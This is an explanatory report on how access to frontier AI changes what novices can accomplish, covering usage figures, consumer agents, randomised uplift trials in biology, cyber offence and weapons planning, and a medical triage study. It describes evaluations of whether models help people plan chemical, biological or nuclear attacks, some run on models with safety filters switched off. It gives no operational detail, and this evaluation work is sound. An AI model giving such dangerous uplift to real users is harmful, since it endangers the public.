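# How Widely Available Frontier AI Models Change What Ordinary Users Can Accomplish

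## What ordinary users can now reach, and the terms used here

General-purpose AI models answer questions, write text and code, interpret images and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train frontier models at great expense and offer access to anyone with a phone or a browser, usually through a free version and several paid ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT made this arrangement normal after its release in late 2022. People with no training in medicine, law, biology or computer security can now put questions in those fields to systems that professionals also use.

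How much AI systems change what ordinary users accomplish is a separate question from how good the systems are. The change is usually called *uplift*, meaning the difference between what a person achieves with AI access and what the same person could achieve with other resources, such as a search engine, a library or a helpful neighbour. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the model leads its user away from a better answer. Most of the interest is in uplift for the *novice*, someone without training or experience in the task at hand. A surgeon is a novice at tenancy law, because education in other subjects doesn't count.

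Many of these abilities are *dual-use*, meaning that people can use them for good or harm. Developers therefore use refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans as *safeguards*, which work only while the developer controls access to the model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) contrasts two forms of access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can charge for use and block misuse. It permanently gives up that control if it publishes the model's parameters (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves), because anyone can then download them and run the model privately. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023, are called *open-weight models*. A later section covers how far they trail the best closed models.

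### Users, plans and prices

By OpenAI's count, about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT in a given week. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said in early November that the figure had risen from one billion in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). In February it was a little over 900 million (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users at the end of July, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). These are company figures, and a weekly count counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who works with the system all day.

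ChatGPT's users are also only part of the total. Its market share fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026 as Google's Gemini grew (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). But doubling the ChatGPT figure would give a poor estimate of how many people use AI, since one person can use several assistants.

Far fewer people pay. Faisal cites OpenAI's figure of more than 100 million subscribers, or about one in twelve weekly users. The company reported 50 million in February, but subscriptions may not have doubled since then, because the February figure covered only consumer plans and the new one includes business plans.

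What a person gets depends on their plan. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI offered models of different strengths, named GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest. The table combines OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) with prices from its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and its Plus plan page. Dots, in the last column, are OpenAI's personal agents.

| Plan | Monthly price | Model in ordinary chat, October 2026 | Access to Dots |
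|---|---|---|---|
| Free, and the low-cost Go | None for Free | GPT-6 Luna | No |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra as an option | Since 29 September 2026, at first outside Europe |

Since October, even free users in the United States have been able to connect their bank accounts and ask questions about their spending. The Go plan adds unlimited everyday text chats and higher limits on images and files. The $20 plan includes a stronger model, quicker replies and research tools, though OpenAI warns that message caps may apply when demand is high. The $500 plan provides the largest allowance and faster service for the top model.

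When a company announces that its best model has passed a difficult test, most users are not using that model. About eleven in twelve weekly users pay nothing, and even paying Go subscribers get Luna in the chat window. A free user in late 2026 has a current model, but calling it a frontier model would stretch the term.

OpenAI's recent figures give a partial picture of how people use these systems, and much of that use is looking things up. Fry told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that ChatGPT handles roughly one search-like query for every five that Google handles. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) defines a ChatGPT search as any question that sets off a web search, typically one that needs up-to-date facts about, say, money or health. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI did not explain how it made the comparison, so the ratio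 is best taken as a rough indication of scale. ClawBeat also gives 250 million weekly users of the voice mode, including dictation, and 1.5 billion images a week. These figures measure activity and do not show whether someone who asked about a rash or a pension got a better answer than a search engine would have given.

### From chatbots to agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account, whereas a chatbot gives answers that the user then acts on. Agents were mostly a product for programmers until consumer versions arrived in 2026. OpenAI's Dots are the best documented of these.

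OpenAI's release notes describe a dot as an always-on agent with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. It then keeps working between conversations. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. Its competitors include Meta's Muse assistant and an agent from the startup Instinct.

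OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes modest chores. One dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another finds that a recently bought television has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. LifeVal, OpenAI's own test for such work, includes tasks like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

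A chatbot can help with the same internet bill only if the customer notices the increase, thinks to ask about it, pastes in the right page and then sends the complaint. The agent can take over most of those steps. It can also do harm directly, for example by sending a mistaken email, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it.

### Model ability, assisted ability and actual use

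Discussions of AI and the public often confuse three things that can differ widely. *Model ability* is what the system achieves when it is given the whole problem and works without a human user in between. *Assisted ability* is what a particular person achieves with the system's help. *Actual use* is what people do with the system, which depends on habit, price, trust and whether they think to ask.

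Model ability can be high while assisted ability stays the same. Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and receives a $900 bill for repainting. Local law forbids landlords to charge for ordinary wear, and tenants have 30 days to object. Given the lease, the bill, the inspection report and the name of the city, a good model writes a correct objection in under a minute.

The tenant, however, assumes that the money is owed and requests a polite letter asking to pay in instalments. The model writes an excellent one, but the tenant should have asked whether the money was owed at all, and the letter may even count as an admission of the debt.

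The tenant might instead ask whether the charge is lawful but leave out the city and the inspection report, not knowing that either matters. The model would then give a sound general account of wear and tear and advise checking the local rules. In both versions, the tenant lacks skill in *elicitation*, which means using good questions, context and tools to draw out a model's abilities. Experienced users do this without much thought. Novices find it hard because learning which facts are relevant is a large part of training in a field.

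A model's errors can also make the uplift negative. Suppose the tenant supplies all the relevant facts and the model gets the law right except for the deadline, which it gives as 60 days, the rule in a neighbouring state. A housing lawyer would question that number, but the tenant doesn't, and objects on day 45, after the real deadline has passed. If the tenant would otherwise have picked up the local tenants' association's free leaflet, which gives the correct deadline, using the model has left them worse off.

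Finally, a tenant's case may fail for reasons that better text cannot fix, even when everything on the screen is right. The tenant may not have taken photographs before handing back the keys, or nobody may turn up at the hearing.

An agent with access to the tenant's mailbox would remove some of these obstacles. It could find the lease without being told to look, and it could send the objection itself. But the tenant would still have to approve the objection, and would be no better at spotting the wrong deadline than before. A user can also get further with a model than the model would get alone, by contributing photographs, knowledge of the building and persistence.

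People who have access to a model may still not use it. A tenant who simply pays the bill, for example, never finds out what the model could have done. Shopping, which consumer agents can already do, offers a hint of this gap. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, puts AI payments at less than 1% of the Black Friday total. That figure is little evidence of reluctance, because Black Friday fell a few days before OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers, and most ChatGPT users could not have used a dot to shop even if they had wanted to.

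Each quantity requires different evidence. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model is scored. The result, a *model-alone score*, measures model ability. Measuring assisted ability requires experiments with people, preferably ones that assign access at random (the next section explains how these work). Usage logs, court filings and submission counts provide evidence about actual use. A finding about one of the three quantities is weak evidence about the others until someone has checked how they are related.

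### The access effect and the performance effect

Progress in AI changes what people can do in two ways. A given capability becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. A given budget also buys more capability, so those with the largest budgets can do things nobody could do before. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, named these the *access effect* and the *performance effect*. Pilz and colleagues later extended the idea from data to computing power, crediting the earlier paper.

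The original argument assumes that a system's performance, *f*(*d*), always rises with the amount of data *d* used to train it. A more efficient training method has the same effect as increasing the data from *d* to a larger amount, *g*(*d*). A developer with data *d* then gets performance *f*(*g*(*d*)) instead of *f*(*d*), which is the performance effect. The developer also needs less data to reach *f*(*d*), which is the access effect. Both effects follow from the same improvement, so neither occurs without the other unless something else intervenes.

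Pilz and colleagues relate performance to money instead of data. An investment buys a number of computing operations, and an algorithm turns those operations into performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same sum buys more performance each year. They illustrate the access effect with a program that recognises images with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They then follow an unnamed "Capability X" through time. At first no one can build a model that has it. The largest investor is the first to build one, a middling company follows, and eventually an individual can afford to build one too, by which time the largest investor has moved on to something better.

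Both papers are about who can train a model, whereas ordinary users pay for access to one. With some care, the same reasoning can be applied to them by replacing the training investment with the price of a plan. Dots went on sale to subscribers on the $100 plan on 29 September 2026 and reached the $20 plan nine weeks later. A month before that expansion, Fry had said that wider access would need a breakthrough in computing efficiency. OpenAI now says that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, as measured by LifeVal.

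That looks like the access effect, but a $20 subscriber in December may not be getting quite what a $100 subscriber got in September. Dots ran on Astra at launch, and OpenAI has since begun routing tasks to models that need less computing power. Prices also depend on strategy as well as cost. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year while it competes with Meta for the same users, and a company in that position might well sell below cost for a time.

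The performance effect benefits everyone who keeps spending the same amount, not only the rich. In October, for example, Go plan subscribers moved from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna in reasoning mode. The users with the most resources reach a new capability first because they start from a higher level of performance.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues observe that many tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little practical value, so smaller actors catch up. A clear letter to a landlord is probably near its ceiling already. In a contest, however, a small advantage over an opponent can matter a great deal, and they give law as an example. If the landlord uses a stronger model to answer the tenant's letter, the tenant may be no closer to winning, even with the new ability to write it. Tucker and colleagues add that the same improvement is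 worth more to those who own complementary resources. They had in mind firms with many customers, but a letting company with complete records and a lawyer on call is in much the same position.

Both papers apply the distinction to harmful uses. Tucker and colleagues argue that the more people have a capability, the more likely it is that one of them has malicious aims. Defenders gain access too, so the net result depends on whether attack or defence benefits more in that field. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest investors will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, so they and governments have time to prepare before it spreads. The value of preparing depends on how long that period lasts.

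## How the effect of AI access on people is measured

People who use AI differ from people who don't. They may be younger, more curious or already better at the task, and any of these could explain better results. If a survey found that AI users wrote stronger letters to their landlords, that would be weak evidence that the AI had improved the letters.

A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by assigning access at random. With enough participants, the groups will be about equal in talent, motivation and experience, and in traits nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then attribute the remaining difference in results to access. Medicine has relied on such trials for decades, but their use with AI models is recent and has no settled standards.

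### The steps of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these steps. The study followed 153 people with little laboratory experience through five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) AI access did not significantly raise the share of participants who completed the core tasks. A later section covers the results in more detail.

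A trial's results apply most directly to people like those it recruits. The researchers advertised around Boston and accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They had little laboratory experience but probably knew more biology than most people, so the trial gives only indirect evidence about the general public.

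Everyone then took the same four-hour course in using AI, including those who would later have no access to it. After the course, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The assignment program used a public source of random numbers, so nobody could choose which group a promising participant joined.

Each participant is analyzed in the group they were randomly assigned to. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not having finished. Excluding them could have unbalanced the groups, because people who quit without AI may differ from those who quit with it.

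A trial measures the effect of AI relative to whatever the control group may use. In this trial, the control group had search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube and read-only access to forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding AI to the internet. The measured effect would probably have been larger if the control group had no internet, and smaller if it could phone an expert.

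Participants know whether they have AI, but the people who score their work don't have to. In this trial, participants submitted samples under coded names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them. Written work is harder to disguise because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts 33 rules from fields such as medicine and psychology, recommends shuffling the answers, removing identifying data and checking that graders agree with each other. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 rules makes trials better.

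Researchers also need to choose the main outcome before they see any data. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, which a researcher could then report as the finding. Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core tasks as their main outcome. They lowered the pass mark for one of these tasks after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

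Some trials add a third group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with public tools, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This design distinguishes between help with making a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

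### Stating the size of an effect

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task using the ordinary internet and 5 succeed. Another 100 also have AI, and 15 succeed. Researchers can express the difference in several ways, and the choice affects how large it looks. The last column of the table shows a second invented case, an easier task on which the number who succeed rises from 60 to 70 in 100.

| Measure | Calculation | From 5 to 15 in 100 | From 60 to 70 in 100 |
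|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | Success rate with AI minus success rate without | 10 points | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | Success rate with AI divided by success rate without | 3.0 | 1.17 |
| Odds ratio | Odds of success with AI divided by odds without | 3.35 | 1.56 |

The term *risk ratio* comes from medicine, where the outcome is often illness or death, but here "risk" means the chance of succeeding. *Odds* are successes divided by failures. They are 15 to 85 with AI and 5 to 95 without it, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.35. Odds ratios are common because standard statistical models produce them, but a reader who mistakes 3.35 for the risk ratio will overestimate the effect. The mistake is more serious on the easier task, where an odds ratio of 1.56 means the success rate is only one-sixth higher with AI.

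AI tripled the success rate on the hard task, but 85 of the 100 people with AI still failed. Estimating how many more people will succeed requires the percentage-point difference and the number of people who try. The ratio alone is not enough, because tripling a one-in-a-million chance only raises it to three in a million.

All of these measures can also show harm, through a negative difference or a ratio below 1. In an early 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, for example, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, according to METR's 2026 update on the research. Some authors therefore avoid the word "uplift", which suggests that people improve. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial), but keep it as the established label.

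*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also objects to the word "uplift" because organisations use it for different things. RAND, an American research organisation, uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it for studies of what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. The paper suggests "treatment effect" instead, which can describe either a gain or a loss in performance.

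### How a small trial can miss a large effect

If the trial of the hard task, where AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 15%, had 20 people in each group instead of 100, then on average one person would succeed without AI and three with it. With groups this small, the AI group would do no better than the control group in about one trial in five, purely by chance. Fewer than one trial in ten would produce a gap large enough to pass a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Most researchers who ran this trial would therefore report "no significant effect", even though AI triples the chance of success.

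With 100 people in each group, and 5 successes without AI and 15 with it, the result is more convincing. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour only about 2% of the time. That passes the usual 5% threshold, but not the 0.5% threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI. The stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely in a young field, but trials that use it need more participants or will miss more real effects.

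Hong and colleagues ran into this problem. They had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But very few people in either group succeeded. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. They calculate that, with successes this rare, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

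The study also recorded how far each participant got, which gives more information from the same number of people. This measures progress, which may not lead to success.

### Scores for the model alone and for experts

If people with AI do no better than people without it, the model may have been weak, or its users may have failed to get the help it could give. Testing the model alone on the same task helps to tell these apart. If it fails, better questions might not have helped the users, but if it succeeds, the problem lies in how the users and the model interact.

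RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a security trial of 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which the benefit of AI was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, and the agents solved each one in under an hour. However, the agents ran on newer models. Without a score for AI working alone from the same period as the trial, it is hard to know how much of the difference came from better models and how much from removing the novice.

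Expert scores help put novice results in context. If 15% of novices succeed with AI, it matters whether 20% or 90% of trained people would have succeeded. But reaching an expert's standard is different from gaining something through AI, because an expert-quality answer adds little if a patient person could have found much the same material with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues therefore test for the two separately. They compare the model's instructions with those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and they use criteria set beforehand to judge whether plans made with the model are better than plans made with public tools. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four weapon domains, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological domain.

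### What practitioners find difficult

In AI trials, unlike most drug trials, the treatment often isn't fixed and the control group can easily get hold of it. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, more of them on biology than on any other subject. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of median size, split into two equal groups, would fail to detect the tripling in the invented example about half the time. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect experience in universities and independent institutes.

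The practitioners described nine difficulties, several of them common in experiments with people. It is hard to choose a fair control group when ordinary software already includes AI. Researchers often can't recruit the people they most want to study. Real attackers don't volunteer, and one team studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Participants know whether they have AI, which may affect their effort. Those without it may get discouraged, or work harder to show they can manage without it. Many details go unpublished for commercial and security reasons, so readers may not learn whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Each result also concerns one model, one group of users and one date, but the people who rely on it usually have to make decisions about later models.

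The other four difficulties do more to explain why trials of AI access disagree with each other and with benchmarks.

**Models that change.** A company can update a model without telling the researchers studying it. Paskov and colleagues rate this as the only one of the nine difficulties that is specific to language models. One practitioner preparing a security study found that a model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group can remain fair, but it measures the effect of using a changing product for several weeks. If participants have different versions at the same time, the comparison itself may not be fair.

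Hong and colleagues chose to let the AI models change during their trial. The AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Keeping the same models throughout would have made the results easier to interpret, but the results would have described models that the public was already replacing. The researchers also used models with safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those filters, which may differ from the help a member of the public would get.

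**Control groups that use AI anyway.** Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the invented control group secretly use AI and do as well with it as the AI group. The control group then averages seven successes instead of five, and the measured difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still admitted to occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

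Practitioners suggest keeping the groups physically apart to prevent cheating, or offering an amnesty at the end so that participants will admit to it. Rewards for success make participants try as hard as someone with a real stake in the outcome would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Some people now refuse to work without AI, which makes its effect harder to measure. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with programmers that randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. More developers than before declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, which lowers the estimate of its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,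 which probably deterred some people. Programmers from the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit is larger but considers its data very weak evidence of how large.

**Users who are still learning.** The practitioner from an AI company expected little benefit for people who had never used AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. A trial's result depends on both the model and its users' skill, and both change over time. Researchers can test this skill beforehand and balance the groups for it, or they can train everyone. Hong and colleagues trained their participants for four hours, which is far less than six months of practice.

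This matters especially for safety, because a trial can show how well people use a model today, but a company deciding whether to release it needs to know how well they will use it in a few years. One practitioner complained that discussions often treat these as the same question. A disappointing result in the first month after release is weak evidence that the model will never help much.

To keep a trial manageable, researchers have to pick one route to a goal, and they usually test only part of it. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to find materials or set up a lab, and they tested the steps as separate tasks. Finding no effect on one route doesn't rule out an effect on others, as one of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed.

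The error can overstate or understate the effect of AI access. The tenant with the $900 repainting bill would count as a success in a trial that graded letters, even if the tenant sent the letter after the deadline and lost the money. A trial that counted only refunds might show no effect, even though people with AI had got much closer to winning. Practitioners suggest that organisations share libraries of tasks so that no single team has to pay to cover every route.

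### Trials and the pace of model releases

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, starts from this fact in a post for METR that draws five lessons. Companies typically release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it. The trial took eight weeks, and the whole project occupied a team of four for more than a year.

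Righetti proposes running trials alongside benchmarks, perhaps twice a year to begin with, rather than running one for every model. Companies would still test each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show how well those scores predict what people can do. He argues that benchmarks used to offer some reassurance by themselves because models scored below human experts in biology. Models now outscore the experts on most of these tests, so a benchmark can no longer rule out a danger in this way.

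Under this plan, some models would reach the public before anyone had tested their effect on people. Righetti considers that tolerable if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. The plan doesn't work when nobody can reverse a release, as with open-weight models, or when too much could go wrong before the next trial. If four releases in eight weeks were typical, about a dozen models would come out between six-monthly trials.

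Cost is a smaller obstacle to trials than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, whereas a trial needs new participants every time. But Righetti says that models beat most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark stays useful for less time than it seems. He adds that it is straightforward to include another model in a trial once the participants are there, though this only helps with models that already exist. In his experience, skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can run the operation.

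Future trials will be harder to run because some of the most serious risks involve teams of experts working on new designs. It is hard to recruit experts and to define success at something new. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting these studies now.

He also warns against treating trials as conclusive, since nobody knows whether they overstate or understate the effect of AI access outside them. They may understate it, in part because 40% of the people with AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models diagnose problems. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

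His last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Recent filters for dangerous questions in biology and related fields probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started only after an alarming result would have to delay its next release or let people use the model without adequate protection until the filters were ready.

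## Members of the public assessing medical symptoms

Most people who wake with a bad headache have no medical training, but they have to work out what it might be and whether to stay in bed, see a doctor or call an ambulance. This task suits a trial because doctors can agree on the right answers beforehand, and researchers can then give the same case to people with a chatbot, people without one and the chatbot alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested all three conditions, with 1,298 UK adults taking part in the first two.

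### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The scenarios included unnecessary details, so participants had to pick out what mattered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers) or no chatbot. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups between August and October 2024, and each participant completed at most two scenarios.

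Participants first chose the service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department, or an ambulance. Only the doctors' choice counted as correct, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Participants then named all the medical conditions they thought relevant to that choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed plausible conditions for each scenario, and a participant succeeded by naming at least one of those conditions.

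Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. (Novices answering biology questions also score below the model alone, as a later section describes.)

Chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, though with 600 answers per group, the trial was too small to reliably detect a gain or loss of a few percentage points. The control group was clearly better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

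Bean and colleagues conclude in their online summary that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. Their data support this for naming conditions but not for deciding where to seek help, which probably matters more to a patient.

The gap between the models and their users should also be interpreted carefully, because even a participant who copied the models' answers exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, reports similarly modest accuracy of 47% to 62% for laypeople and 58% to 76% for language models.

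The models working alone lead participants by about 60 points in identifying conditions, but the scoring may exaggerate this gap. An answer needed only one match, and the scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list had a better chance of being counted correct. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when they worked alone, part of their lead came from their longer lists.

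The participants were also acting as patients, for £2.25 each, and had no real headache to worry about. Real patients might try harder, or might describe their symptoms less clearly because they are in pain. This applies equally to the control group, so it casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the comparison.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned. This separates the loss that occurred before the model made its suggestions from the loss that occurred after.

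| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first part of the loss often began with the participant's opening message. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in seven of the 16, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the model had only the incomplete description. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which may point to gallstones.

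Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario described it to GPT-4o in similar words. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces one of the messages, which mentions a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested to that participant a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. It told the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat the different replies as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said the headache came on suddenly, a well-known warning sign of bleeding on the brain. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began. Even without that detail, the first reply was poor, because the symptoms described can also mean meningitis.

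Some errors had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, the model focused its response on one unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second part of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when at most about half of the participants who saw one included it in their final answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

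Command R+ illustrates how poorly a model's score when tested alone predicted its users' results. It was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions in that test and the most likely to mention a relevant one in conversation, but its users did no better than users of the other two.

Participants also differed in how they used the chatbot. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to raise. One trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms in the kidney stone scenario, one participant noticed, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. In a later analysis of conversations from the trial, *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), experts found the models weak at structuring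 a consultation, which was more apparent in longer conversations.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the failures

Testing a medical chatbot on another model costs much less than testing it on people. Bean and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play the patient. They instructed it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

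The test with simulated patients was too easy, and its results were also a poor guide to where people struggle most. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher on the level of care, human users of the same model scored only two or three points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores.

The simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Human participants given the same scenario split between right and wrong answers because they left out different facts, asked different questions and trusted the replies to different degrees. The simulated patients probably varied less because a model reading from a scenario passes on the details in much the same way every time, and so rarely makes the omissions that caused problems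 in the trial.

Exam scores were no better at predicting how users would do. The researchers took 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions for a scenario correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on that scenario.

### Laypeople with newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. Nobody has yet shown that the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do when using it has narrowed. No published trial appears to have given laypeople a model from 2025 or 2026 and compared their decisions with both the model's own and those of people without AI.

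A trial by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology could provide the answer. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to its registry entry. The trial compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone and doctors as additional benchmarks, according to Veeva's listing. The results do not seem to have been published.

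Other studies suggest what might narrow the gap. In the randomised trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants judged how urgent a case was, consulted either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and then judged again. With Ada, which leads users through a series of questions, their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT it stayed at about 54%, and participants became worse at recognising cases that needed no doctor, with accuracy on those cases falling from 16.3% to 8.1%. When participants started out wrong and Ada gave them the correct answer, they switched to it only 37% of the time.

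If part of the problem is that users don't know what to mention, a chatbot that interviews them should do better. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users who had real symptoms. Each user was randomly assigned to one of five versions of a system built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information before listing possible diagnoses. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from the standard medical list or the model chose its own.

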